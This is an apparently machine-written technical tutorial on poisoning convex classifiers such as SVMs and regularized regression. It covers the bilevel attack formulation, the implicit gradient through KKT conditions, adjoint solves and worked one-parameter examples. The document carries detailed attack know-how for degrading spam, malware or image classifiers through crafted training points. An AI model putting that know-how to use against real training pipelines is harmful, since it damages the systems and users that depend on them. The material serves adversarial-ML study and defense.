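# Gradient-based data poisoning of convex classifiers through their optimality conditions

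## Poisoning a convex learner: the problem and the terms

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. For example, an attacker might send messages that a spam filter's owner will collect and use in the next round of training, so that the retrained filter makes more mistakes, or makes the particular mistakes the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the trained model alone and alters the inputs it receives. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a spammer who evades a filter by writing "che4p" for "cheap". Mathematically, an evader studies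 how a fixed function responds to its input, whereas a poisoner has to work out how the function itself changes when a training example changes.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, classifies poisoning attacks by their aim. Indiscriminate attacks raise the model's error on clean data generally, targeted attacks cause errors on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks teach the model to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced the gradient-based attack, which is indiscriminate. Poisoning attacks had already been made on worm-signature generators in 2006 and on the SpamBayes spam filter in 2008, although Biggio and colleagues described earlier work as confined to simple anomaly detectors. The SpamBayes attack, in *Exploiting Machine Learning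 to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008), made the filter useless with access to 1% of the training messages. The 2012 attack differed in how it found the poison, which was by following a gradient through the solution of the training problem.

### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker in the 2012 paper knows the victim's learning algorithm and training data, and can draw fresh examples from the same source. The attacker cannot edit the existing data but can add to it, for example by submitting malware samples to a repository that supplies a detector's training set. In the simplest case, the attacker adds a single poison point $(x_c, y_c)$, with features $x_c$ and label $y_c$. The attacker chooses the label arbitrarily at the start and then changes only the features. The 2014 chapter adds a box constraint, which keeps each feature between a lower and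 an upper limit, like the brightness of a pixel. If there are several poison points, their number is called the poisoning budget and is usually given as a share of the training set.

Few real attackers have the victim's whole training set, and Biggio and colleagues called the assumption generally unrealistic. They made it because extra knowledge can only help an attacker, so an attack with full knowledge serves as a worst-case analysis of what less informed attackers could do. (An attacker without the data might use a surrogate, a similar data set from the same source.) In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) accordingly speak of "empirical upper bounds" on the damage. The qualifier "empirical" matters because the case is the worst only with respect to knowledge. A gradient method finds a good poison point but not necessarily the best one, so the damage it achieves is a lower bound on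 what a fully informed attacker could do.

Control over the label is also a strong assumption. Many spam filters take their labels from users, and a spammer who can send any message still can't dictate how recipients will mark it. The 2012 paper lists this among its practical limitations.

### The attack as a bilevel problem

Write $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ for the clean training examples and $w$ for the model's parameters. The learner, meaning the training procedure under attack, receives the clean examples together with the poison point and returns the parameters that minimize a training objective $F$:

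$$\hat w(x_c)=\arg\min_w F(w;x_c),\qquad F(w;x_c)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;x_i,y_i)+\ell(w;x_c,y_c)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on one example, and the last term is a penalty on large parameters. The attacker holds a separate validation set of $m$ clean examples $(x_k', y_k')$ and chooses the poison point so as to make the trained model do badly on them:

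$$\max_{x_c}\; L(x_c)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ell\big(\hat w(x_c);x_k',y_k'\big)\qquad\text{with } x_c \text{ inside the box.}$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimization problem that contains the solution of another one. The inner problem is the learner's minimization, and the outer problem is the attacker's maximization. Cinà and colleagues point out that these objectives conflict, since the learner minimizes a loss and the attacker maximizes one on data from the same distribution.

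The attacker uses a separate validation set because they care about errors on future inputs. The training loss is a poor guide to those errors, partly because the training data includes the poison point itself. The attacker maximizes a loss, which changes gradually as $x_c$ moves, rather than the number of mistakes. The number of mistakes stays constant while $x_c$ moves a little and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move $x_c$.

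The same template covers many other attacks, such as those that change several points or change labels instead of features. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) uses it to attack a regression model. The attacker takes real training points and perturbs only their responses, the numbers the model should predict. A total perturbation of 3% of the size of the response vector more than doubled the validation error from 8.48 on clean data.

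### Losses, penalties and convexity

A linear classifier computes a score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ and predicts the class $+1$ or $-1$ according to the score's sign. With labels $y=\pm1$, the product $y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right and large when it is right by a wide margin. Three losses recur in the poisoning literature, all functions of this product.

| Loss | Formula | Value at $yf=2$ | at $yf=0$ | at $yf=-1$ |
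|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $(1-yf)^2$ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-yf})$ | 0.13 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-yf)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The squared loss comes from regression and equals $(f-y)^2$ for labels $\pm1$. It penalizes even correct predictions when $yf$ exceeds 1. The logistic loss is smooth and never reaches zero, so every training point has some influence on the model. The hinge loss has a kink at $yf=1$ and is exactly zero beyond it, so points beyond the kink have no influence on the model.

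A function $F$ is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph:

$$F(\theta w+(1-\theta)v)\le\theta F(w)+(1-\theta)F(v)\quad\text{for } 0\le\theta\le1 .$$

Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one. All the losses in the table are convex in the parameters of a linear classifier, and so are their sums. $F$ is strongly convex if it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, or formally, if $F(w)-\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$ is still convex for some $\mu>0$. If $F$ has second derivatives, this is equivalent to every eigenvalue of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, being at least $\mu$. A strongly convex training objective has exactly one minimizer. The attacker needs strong convexity or a similar condition, because otherwise $\hat w(x_c)$ may not be a well-defined function of the poison point, and even if it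 is, it may not have a derivative.

Regularization supplies the missing curvature by adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. Suppose a logistic classifier has one parameter, no bias $b$, and two training points, $x=1$ with label $+1$ and $x=-1$ with label $-1$. The total loss is $2\log(1+e^{-w})$, which keeps falling as $w$ grows, so it has no minimizer. Any positive $\lambda$ makes the objective eventually rise as $w$ grows and gives it a unique minimizer.

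Only the inner problem, training the learner, is assumed to be convex. The attacker's objective $L(x_c)$ is in general neither convex nor concave in the poison point, so the outer search can end at a local maximum that is not global.

### The KKT conditions

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are equations and inequalities that characterize the solution of a constrained problem. Suppose the problem is to minimize $F(w)$ subject to inequality constraints $h_j(w)\le0$ and equality constraints $e_k(w)=0$. At a solution there are multipliers $\alpha_j$ and $\nu_k$, one for each constraint, such that

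$$\begin{aligned}
&\nabla F(w)+\sum_j\alpha_j\nabla h_j(w)+\sum_k\nu_k\nabla e_k(w)=0 &&\text{(stationarity)}\\
&h_j(w)\le0,\quad e_k(w)=0 &&\text{(primal feasibility)}\\
&\alpha_j\ge0 &&\text{(dual feasibility)}\\
&\alpha_j\,h_j(w)=0 &&\text{(complementary slackness)}
\end{aligned}$$

Stationarity means that the push from the constraints exactly cancels the objective's downhill pull on the solution. Primal feasibility means that the solution obeys the constraints. Dual feasibility means that an inequality constraint can push the solution only back into the permitted region. Complementary slackness means that at least one of $\alpha_j$ and $h_j(w)$ is zero, so an inequality constraint pushes only if the solution is touching it.

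Minimizing $w^2$ subject to $w\ge1$ illustrates all four conditions. In standard form the constraint is $h(w)=1-w\le0$, so stationarity requires $2w-\alpha=0$. The solution is $w=1$, on the constraint boundary, with multiplier $\alpha=2$. Relaxing the constraint to $w\ge-1$ moves the solution to $w=0$, where the constraint is inactive and the multiplier is zero.

For a convex problem (convex $F$ and $h_j$, linear $e_k$), the conditions are sufficient, so any point that satisfies them is a global minimum. They are also necessary when all the constraints are linear, as they are for the support vector machine. Without constraints, the only remaining condition is stationarity, which requires the gradient of the training objective to be zero. Ridge regression, which combines the squared loss with the penalty above, has no constraints. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models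 with Categorical Features* (2025) therefore reduces the whole learner to one equation per parameter, with clean and poison points in the same sum.

### The support vector machine and its three kinds of training point

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that separates the two classes with as wide a margin as possible while tolerating some violations. It solves the following problem, known as the primal:

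$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12 w^\top w+C\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\ge1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge0 .$$

The slack variable $\xi_i$ measures how far example $i$ falls short of the margin. At the solution it equals the hinge loss, so the problem is equivalent to regularized hinge-loss training, with $C$ in the role of $1/\lambda$. A larger $C$ penalizes margin violations more heavily. The objective does not penalize the bias $b$, so it is not strongly convex in $b$.

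Now apply the KKT conditions, with a multiplier $\alpha_i$ for each margin constraint and $\beta_i$ for each constraint $\xi_i\ge0$. Stationarity with respect to $w$, $b$ and $\xi_i$ gives

$$w=\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_iy_i=0,\qquad \alpha_i+\beta_i=C .$$

The model is thus a weighted sum of training examples, and because $\beta_i$ cannot be negative, no weight $\alpha_i$ can exceed $C$. Substituting these relations back turns the primal into the dual problem, in which the weights are the only unknowns:

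$$\min_{\alpha}\ \tfrac12\alpha^\top Q\alpha-\sum_i\alpha_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\alpha_iy_i=0,\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le C,$$

where $Q_{ij}=y_iy_jK_{ij}$ and $K_{ij}=x_i^\top x_j$. The features enter only through these inner products. Replacing them with another suitable similarity measure, a kernel function, produces a classifier with a curved boundary at no change to the rest of the algebra.

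Complementary slackness then sorts the training points by their dual weight. If $\alpha_i=0$, then $\beta_i=C$ is positive, so the slack is zero and the example lies on the correct side, at or beyond the margin; it is a reserve point. If $\alpha_i$ lies strictly between 0 and $C$, both constraints are tight and the example sits exactly on the margin, $y_if(x_i)=1$. Such margin points fix the bias. If $\alpha_i=C$, the example is an error point, inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary altogether. Biggio and colleagues compress this in the 2012 paper into one quantity per training point:

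$$g_i=\sum_jQ_{ij}\alpha_j+y_ib-1\;\begin{cases}>0&\text{reserve}\\=0&\text{margin}\\<0&\text{error.}\end{cases}$$

(Ties are possible, where a point sits exactly on the margin with a weight of exactly 0 or $C$. The strict inequalities assume them away.)

Five points on a line are enough to illustrate all three kinds. Let the positive examples lie at $3$, $1$ and $-\tfrac12$, the negative ones at $-1$ and $\tfrac12$, and let $C=2$. The solution is $w=1$, $b=0$.

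| Example | $y_if(x_i)$ | Weight $\alpha_i$ | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=3$, $y=+1$ | $3$ | $0$ | reserve |
| $x=1$, $y=+1$ | $1$ | $\tfrac32$ | margin |
| $x=-1$, $y=-1$ | $1$ | $\tfrac32$ | margin |
| $x=-\tfrac12$, $y=+1$ | $-\tfrac12$ | $2$ | error |
| $x=\tfrac12$, $y=-1$ | $-\tfrac12$ | $2$ | error |

The weighted sum equals $w$, as it should, since $\tfrac32+\tfrac32-1-1=1=w$, and the weights in each class add up to $\tfrac72$. Moving the reserve point from 3 to 10 doesn't change the model, so a poison point that becomes a reserve point has no effect. An error point has the maximum weight $C$, but it contributes $Cy_ix_i$ to $w$, which grows with the features. Capping the weight therefore doesn't limit the point's influence, which is one reason the attacker's box matters.

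### A model without a formula

For some learners, the effect of a poison point is easy to write down. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that learns the mean of its $n$ training points and flags any point too far from it. Moving one training point by a distance $\delta$ moves the mean by $\delta/n$ in the same direction. An attacker who wants to move the mean toward a target can work out the best position for each new point by hand. Ridge regression also has an explicit solution, though its formula includes a matrix inverse.

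The SVM and logistic regression have no closed-form solution, so their parameters must be found with an iterative solver. The poison point affects the attacker's objective, the test loss, only through those parameters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) attributes the difficulty of the attacker's problem to this indirect dependence, since the parameters are a complicated function of the poison point.

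An attacker could retrain the model at every candidate position of the poison point. Biggio and colleagues did this in 2012 for a toy problem with two features, to draw the error surface over a square. But their other experiments used images of handwritten digits with $28\times28=784$ pixels, where estimating a single gradient by nudging each pixel in turn would take 784 retrainings, and the attack requires a new gradient at every step. The attacker can instead use the KKT conditions, a set of equations that the trained model satisfies wherever the poison point is. The attacker can differentiate these equations without solving them first, and the resulting gradient of the attacker's objective is called the implicit gradient.

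## Differentiating the optimality conditions

Suppose the learner's training objective $F(w;x_c)$ is smooth and strongly convex, and the learner has no constraints. Stationarity is then the only KKT condition. Write $G$ for the gradient of $F$ with respect to the model's $d$ parameters, so that the condition becomes

$$G(w,x_c)=\nabla_wF(w;x_c)=0 .$$

These $d$ equations in $d$ unknowns have only one solution, the trained model $\hat w(x_c)$, because $F$ is strongly convex. The attacker can therefore replace the inner problem with the equations without losing or adding any candidates. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, make this replacement for logistic regression with a squared penalty, which keeps the objective strongly convex whatever poison points the attacker adds. For a non-convex learner the replacement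 would be inexact, because saddle points and poor local minima also satisfy $G=0$.

### The implicit gradient

An equation can define $y$ as a function of $x$ even when it isn't solved for $y$. On the unit circle, $x^2+y^2=1$, differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives $2x+2y\,\frac{dy}{dx}=0$, so the slope is $-x/y$. The formula is undefined at $(1,0)$, where the tangent is vertical and $y$ is not a function of $x$ near that point.

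The implicit function theorem extends this to systems of equations. Pacaud's tutorial *Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Nonlinear Programming* (2025) gives the version for optimization. Suppose $G$ is continuously differentiable, $G(w,x_c)=0$ at some pair $(w,x_c)$, and the $d\times d$ matrix $\partial G/\partial w$ is invertible there. Then for every poison point close to $x_c$, the equations have exactly one solution close to $w$, and this solution is a differentiable function of the poison point. Here $\partial G/\partial w$ is the Hessian $H$ of the training objective, and strong convexity makes it invertible everywhere.

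Since $G(\hat w(x_c),x_c)$ is zero wherever the poison point is, its total derivative is zero too:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat w}{dx_c}+\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_c}=0
\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad
\frac{d\hat w}{dx_c}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_c}.$$

The matrix $\partial G/\partial x_c$ measures how much a small move of the poison point changes $G$ in the stationarity equations $G = 0$ while the parameters stay fixed. Multiplying it by $-H^{-1}$ gives the parameter change that makes the equations hold again. Where the objective curves weakly, this change is large, so a model with little regularization can be very sensitive to a single point.

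Only one term of the training objective contains $x_c$, so $\partial G/\partial x_c$ is easy to compute. For a linear classifier without bias, let $\varphi(s)$ be the loss on the poison point as a function of its score $s=w^\top x_c$, with the label fixed. The point contributes $\varphi'(s)\,x_c$ to $G$, and therefore

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_c}=\varphi'(s)\,I+\varphi''(s)\,x_cw^\top .$$

One can think of the poison point as pulling the parameters along the line through $x_c$ with strength $\varphi'(s)$. Moving the point changes the direction of the pull, which gives the first term. It also changes the score, and therefore the strength of the pull, which gives the second term.

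The chain rule then connects the parameters to the attacker's objective $L$, the loss on clean validation data:

$$\nabla_{x_c}L=\Big(\frac{d\hat w}{dx_c}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_wL=-\Big(\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_c}\Big)^{\!\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_wL .$$

This is the implicit gradient. The attacker evaluates all the derivatives on the right at the trained parameters, so each gradient requires training the model only once. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) adds a term for models whose predictions depend directly on the poison point, such as a kernel SVM in which that point has a positive dual weight.

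At each iteration, the attacker trains the model with the current poison point, computes the implicit gradient, and moves the point a short distance along it. If the move takes the point outside the permitted box, the attacker projects it back. The attack stops when a step no longer raises the validation loss noticeably.

### A classifier with one parameter

A one-dimensional least-squares classifier shows the whole calculation. It predicts the sign of $wx$ and has no bias. The clean training points are $x=1$ with label $+1$ and $x=-1$ with label $-1$, and the attacker adds a poison point $x_c$ with label $-1$. The learner minimizes half the summed squared errors plus $w^2/2$:

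$$F(w;x_c)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac12(-w+1)^2+\tfrac12(wx_c+1)^2+\tfrac12w^2 .$$

Differentiating with respect to $w$ gives the stationarity condition

$$G(w,x_c)=(3+x_c^2)\,w-2+x_c=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat w=\frac{2-x_c}{3+x_c^2}.$$

This learner has an explicit formula for $\hat w$, so we can check the implicit gradient against the exact one. The attacker's objective is half the squared error on one validation point, $x=1$ with label $+1$, so $L=\frac12(\hat w-1)^2$. On clean data alone, the learner returns $\hat w=\frac23$, with a validation loss of 0.056.

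Let the attack begin at $x_c=1$. The poison point is then a copy of the clean positive example with its label flipped, which is how both Biggio and colleagues and Muñoz-González and colleagues start their attacks. The trained parameter is $\hat w=\frac14$, and the ingredients of the gradient are

$$H=3+x_c^2=4,\qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial x_c}=2x_c\hat w+1=1.5,\qquad \frac{d\hat w}{dx_c}=-\frac{1.5}{4}=-0.375 .$$

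Of the 1.5, the changing line of pull accounts for $\varphi'=1.25$ and the changing strength for the other 0.25. The derivative of the validation loss with respect to $w$ is $\hat w-1=-0.75$, so

$$\frac{dL}{dx_c}=(-0.75)\times(-0.375)=0.28125 .$$

The loss at this point is also 0.28125, by coincidence. Retraining at $x_c=1.01$ and dividing the change in loss by 0.01 gives 0.2810, which agrees with the derivative.

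The gradient is positive, so the attacker moves the point to the right. Based on the gradient, moving it to $x_c=1.4$ should raise the loss by $0.4\times0.28125$, from 0.281 to 0.394. The loss after retraining is 0.386. The prediction is slightly too high because the gradient shrinks to 0.237 at $x_c=1.4$. The table gives the same quantities over a wider range.

| $x_c$ | $\hat w$ | $d\hat w/dx_c$ | Loss $L$ | $dL/dx_c$ |
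|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-3$ | $0.417$ | $0.125$ | $0.170$ | $-0.073$ |
| $-1$ | $0.750$ | $0.125$ | $0.031$ | $-0.031$ |
| $2-\sqrt7\approx-0.65$ | $0.774$ | $0$ | $0.025$ | $0$ |
| $0$ | $0.667$ | $-0.333$ | $0.056$ | $0.111$ |
| $1$ | $0.250$ | $-0.375$ | $0.281$ | $0.281$ |
| $1.4$ | $0.121$ | $-0.270$ | $0.386$ | $0.237$ |
| $2$ | $0$ | $-0.143$ | $0.500$ | $0.143$ |
| $2+\sqrt7\approx4.65$ | $-0.108$ | $0$ | $0.613$ | $0$ |
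| $10$ | $-0.078$ | $0.005$ | $0.581$ | $-0.006$ |

The gradient is zero where $2x_c\hat w+1=0$. Substituting the formula for $\hat w$ gives $x_c^2-4x_c-3=0$, with solutions $x_c=2\pm\sqrt7$. The best attack is $2+\sqrt7$, about 4.65. There $\hat w$ is about $-0.108$, so the classifier is reversed and gets both clean points wrong. Moving the point further right weakens the attack, since a point at $x_c=10$ needs only $w=-0.1$ to reach its target score of $-1$. The reversal doesn't measure how fragile classifiers are in practice, because the attacker supplies one of only three training points. The result also depends on the box. If the attacker had to stay within the range of the clean data, from $-1$ to $1$, the best position would be $x_c=1$ and the classifier would still get both clean points right.

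The other solution, $2-\sqrt7$, is the worst place for the attacker, and an ascent that starts to the left of it moves further left. If the attacker starts at $x_c=-1$, with a correctly labelled copy of the clean negative example, the gradient is negative. Each step therefore takes the point toward $-\infty$, and the loss rises toward 0.5 without reaching it, well short of the 0.613 on the other side. The damage is also of a different kind. The poison point stays on the correct side of the boundary, but the squared loss penalizes its large score, so the learner shrinks $w$ toward zero. Because $w$ never becomes negative, the error rate on the clean data stays at zero even though the attacker's loss grows many times over.

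The attack that gradient ascent finds depends on the starting point, even with a single parameter and a strictly convex learner. The obvious remedy is to try several starting points, but this does not guarantee finding the best attack in 784 dimensions.

### One linear system instead of many

With many parameters, the order of multiplication in the implicit gradient determines the amount of computation. Suppose there are $q$ poison points with $d$ features each, and the model also has $d$ parameters, as a linear classifier without bias does. The attacker then controls $qd$ numbers. The Jacobian, which is the derivative of the parameters with respect to these numbers, is a $d \times qd$ matrix, and computing each column requires solving a linear system with the matrix $H$. For ten poison points with 784 pixels each, that is 7,840 linear systems and a matrix with about 6.1 million entries.

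The attacker has no use for most of this. The gradient needs the Jacobian only after multiplication by $\nabla_wL$, and doing that multiplication first leaves a single system to solve:

$$Hv=\nabla_wL,\qquad\text{then}\qquad \nabla_{x_c}L=-\Big(\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_c}\Big)^{\!\top}v\quad\text{for each poison point.}$$

The vector $v$ doesn't depend on which poison point moves, so the attacker computes it once and reuses it for all $q$ points. Each entry $-v_j$ is the change in validation loss per unit of imbalance in the $j$-th stationarity equation. In the one-parameter example, $v=-0.75/4=-0.1875$, and multiplying by $-1.5$ gives 0.28125 again.

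Pacaud calls this second route the adjoint sensitivity. The forward sensitivity gives the change in the whole model that results from a chosen change in the poison points, also with a single linear solve. The adjoint is better suited to an attacker with one objective and many features to adjust.

| | Whole Jacobian | Adjoint |
|---|---|---|
| Linear systems with matrix $H$ | $qd$ | $1$ |
| Time to solve them, once $H$ is factorized | $O(qd^3)$ | $O(d^2)$ |
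| Time for the remaining products | $O(qd^2)$ | $O(qd^2)$ |
| Numbers to store besides $H$ | $qd^2$ | $d$ |

Both routes still have to deal with the Hessian. Storing it takes memory of order $d^2$, and factorizing or inverting it takes time of order $d^3$, which Muñoz-González and colleagues regard as prohibitive in many practical settings. Conjugate gradients, an iterative method for linear systems, gets around this because it never uses $H$ itself, only products of $H$ with a vector. A product of this kind costs about as much as two gradients of the training objective, since for a small number $h$

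$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla_wF(w+hz;x_c)-\nabla_wF(w;x_c)}{h}.$$

The same trick gives the product with $\partial G/\partial x_c$, using the gradient of $F$ with respect to the features:

$$\Big(\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_c}\Big)^{\!\top}v\approx\frac{\nabla_{x_c}F(w+hv;x_c)-\nabla_{x_c}F(w;x_c)}{h}.$$

In the one-parameter example, $\nabla_{x_c}F=w(wx_c+1)$, and with $h=0.01$ the second formula gives a gradient of 0.2809 instead of 0.28125. The attacker can thus work with vectors of length $d$ throughout. Each step of the attack requires one training and one linear solve, whereas perturbing the features one at a time would require $qd$ retrainings.

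The adjoint gives the gradient for all the poison points at once, but Muñoz-González and colleagues describe optimizing the points one at a time, in several passes over the set, while the others stay fixed. Each subproblem is smaller, but moving any single point requires a new training run.

### Learners with constraints

For a learner with constraints, the stationarity condition contains multipliers, which change with the model when the training data changes. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) treats these multipliers as additional unknowns. It also considers a more general attacker than the one above, who may alter any continuous part of the training set $D$, including existing points, and minimizes the sum of a risk and an effort. The risk might be the squared distance between the trained model and a target model, which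 is the parameter vector the attacker wants the learner to produce. The effort might be the squared size of the changes to the data.

Let the learner have $r$ inequality constraints $h_j(w)\le0$ and $s$ equality constraints $e_k(w)=0$, with multipliers $\alpha_j$ and $\nu_k$. The equations among the KKT conditions form the system

$$\Phi(w,\alpha,\nu;D)=\begin{pmatrix}\nabla_wF+\sum_j\alpha_j\nabla h_j+\sum_k\nu_k\nabla e_k\\[2pt] \alpha_jh_j(w),\quad j=1,\dots,r\\[2pt] e_k(w),\quad k=1,\dots,s\end{pmatrix}=0 .$$

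There are $d+r+s$ equations and as many unknowns, so the implicit function theorem applies as before, provided the square matrix below has full rank:

$$\frac{d(w,\alpha,\nu)}{dD}=-\Big[\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial w}\ \Big|\ \frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial\alpha}\ \Big|\ \frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial\nu}\Big]^{-1}\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial D}.$$

The first $d$ rows of the result give the derivative of the model, and the remaining rows the derivatives of the multipliers. The inequalities $h_j\le0$ and $\alpha_j\ge0$ do not appear in $\Phi$. Their job is to pick out the trained model from among the solutions of the equations, which can have several. From here the attacker applies the chain rule and takes projected gradient steps, as in the unconstrained case. (Mei and Zhu's update rule has a plus sign in front of the gradient. Since their attacker minimizes, a descent step needs a minus.)

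Complementary slackness is the new ingredient, and its derivative, for constraints that don't involve the data, is

$$h_j\,\frac{d\alpha_j}{dD}+\alpha_j\,\nabla h_j^\top\frac{dw}{dD}=0 .$$

If the constraint is inactive, then $h_j<0$ and $\alpha_j=0$, so the equation gives $d\alpha_j/dD=0$. The multiplier stays at zero and the constraint has no local effect. If the constraint is active with a positive multiplier, then $h_j=0$ and the equation gives $\nabla h_j^\top\,dw/dD=0$. The model can then move only along the boundary of the constraint, so the constraint behaves locally like an equality.

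Adding the constraint $w\ge0$ to the least-squares example shows both cases. It could represent a designer's prior knowledge that larger values of the feature indicate the positive class. In standard form, $h(w)=-w\le0$, and the system is

$$(3+x_c^2)\,w-2+x_c-\alpha=0,\qquad -\alpha w=0 .$$

At $x_c=1$ the constraint is inactive, with $w=0.25$ and $\alpha=0$. Differentiating the two equations gives

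$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-1\\0&-0.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}dw/dx_c\\ d\alpha/dx_c\end{pmatrix}=-\begin{pmatrix}1.5\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

so $d\alpha/dx_c=0$ and $dw/dx_c=-0.375$, the same as without the constraint. At $x_c=3$ the unconstrained learner would return a negative parameter, so the constrained one returns $w=0$, with $\alpha=1$. Now

$$\begin{pmatrix}12&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}dw/dx_c\\ d\alpha/dx_c\end{pmatrix}=-\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

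which gives $dw/dx_c=0$ and $d\alpha/dx_c=1$. Moving the poison point further right presses the model harder against the constraint without changing it. The implicit gradient is zero, and the attacker's loss stays at 0.5. At $x_c=2$, where the constraint just becomes active, both $w$ and $\alpha$ are zero. The second row of the matrix vanishes and no inverse exists. The parameter has a slope of $-\frac17$ on the left of this point and $0$ on the right, so there is no single derivative for the formula to return.

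Mei and Zhu's method requires a convex and regular learner and an attacker who changes continuous quantities, which excludes flipping labels. They applied it to SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. They note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general. Gradient steps on the implicit function find a local optimum unless the attack problem has more structure, so "optimal" in their title does not always mean globally optimal. They report a proof that one of their SVM attack problems is convex, but the least-squares example above has two separate directions of ascent.

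### Origins in sensitivity analysis and hyperparameter tuning

This mathematics comes from sensitivity analysis, the branch of optimization theory concerned with how a problem's solution moves when a parameter changes. Fiacco (1976), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Nonlinear Programming Using Penalty Methods*, applied the implicit function theorem to the KKT equations of a general constrained problem, with complementary slackness written as a product, as in Mei and Zhu's system. His theorem also gives conditions under which the matrix is invertible. The problem must curve upward in the directions that the active constraints leave open, the gradients of the active constraints must be linearly independent, and each active inequality constraint must have a strictly positive multiplier. The last condition fails at $x_c=2$.

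Fiacco used the derivatives to estimate the solution of a changed problem without solving it. In the unconstrained least-squares example, the first-order estimate of the parameter at $x_c=1.4$ is $0.25-0.4\times0.375=0.10$, and the true value is 0.121. He used the penalty methods in his title to approximate the derivatives before the exact solution is known.

The technique entered machine learning as a way to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the penalty weight $\lambda$ that are fixed before training. Tuning is also a bilevel problem, because the hyperparameters are chosen to minimize validation error, which depends on them through the trained model. *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters* (Bengio, 2000) used the implicit function theorem to derive the gradient of the validation criterion with respect to the hyperparameters, a formula that involves second derivatives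 of the training criterion. The poisoning problem has the same form, except that the attacker chooses the features of a training point instead of the penalty weight and maximizes the validation error instead of minimizing it.

Tuning and poisoning are even more closely related for SVMs. In *Choosing Multiple Parameters for Support Vector Machines* (2002), Chapelle, Vapnik and colleagues wrote the dual weights and the bias as the solution of a linear system, which they differentiated with respect to the kernel parameters. The system's matrix contains the label-signed kernel values between support vectors, bordered by a row and a column of labels. A matrix of the same form appears in the 2012 poisoning attack, where the kernel values change because the poison point moves. Biggio and colleagues credit a different source for it, Cauwenberghs and Poggio's method for updating a trained SVM when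 a new example arrives. The tuning results give some idea of how much gradients can help in a bilevel problem. On five benchmark data sets, choosing two settings by gradient descent on error estimates took between 3 and 15 SVM trainings on average, while cross-validation over a grid took 500.

The single linear solve also comes from this literature. In *An Efficient Method for Gradient-Based Adaptation of Hyperparameters in SVM Models*, Keerthi, Sindhwani and Chapelle wanted to give each input feature its own weight in the kernel. For images of handwritten digits, this means more than 700 hyperparameters, and the naive calculation solves a separate linear system for each. They reorganized the calculation so that it solves only one system in total. With 32,000 training examples and two hyperparameters, their gradient method took 382 minutes and a grid search took 5,331, and both reached a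 test error of 0.91%. A poisoner's problem resembles the case with many hyperparameters, because each feature of each poison point is a separate quantity to adjust.

In *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2020) extended tuning to a larger scale. They combined the implicit function theorem with efficient approximations to the inverse Hessian, and tuned millions of hyperparameters of neural networks with millions of weights. Users also no longer have to work out the derivatives by hand. With *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation*, they write the optimality conditions as a Python function, which is $G$ or $\Phi$ for the learners above, and automatic differentiation supplies the derivatives.

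## The 2012 attack on support vector machines

The implicit gradient for an unconstrained learner requires inverting a Hessian, but the SVM has no usable Hessian because its hinge loss has a kink exactly where the margin points lie. Biggio and colleagues therefore worked with the SVM's dual problem, whose unknowns are the weights $\alpha_i$ and the bias $b$, and differentiated its KKT conditions. This gives a linear system with one unknown for each margin point and one for the bias. In their main experiment, which used 100 training images of 784 pixels each, the system has at most about a hundred unknowns.

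The published equations omit a factor and a minus sign. Neither error invalidates the method, but anyone who implements the final formula as printed will move the poison point in the wrong direction.

### The validation loss in terms of margins

The quantity $g_i=y_if(x_i)-1$ sorts the training points into reserve, margin and error points. The attacker can compute the same quantity for a validation example $(x_k',y_k')$, which has no dual weight of its own:

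$$g_k=\sum_jQ_{kj}\alpha_j+y_k'b-1,\qquad Q_{kj}=y_k'y_jK(x_k',x_j).$$

The sum runs over all the training points, including the poison point. The hinge loss on the validation example is $-g_k$ if $g_k$ is negative and zero otherwise, so the attacker's objective is

$$L(x_c)=\sum_{k=1}^m(-g_k)_+,\qquad\text{where }(z)_+=\max(0,z).$$

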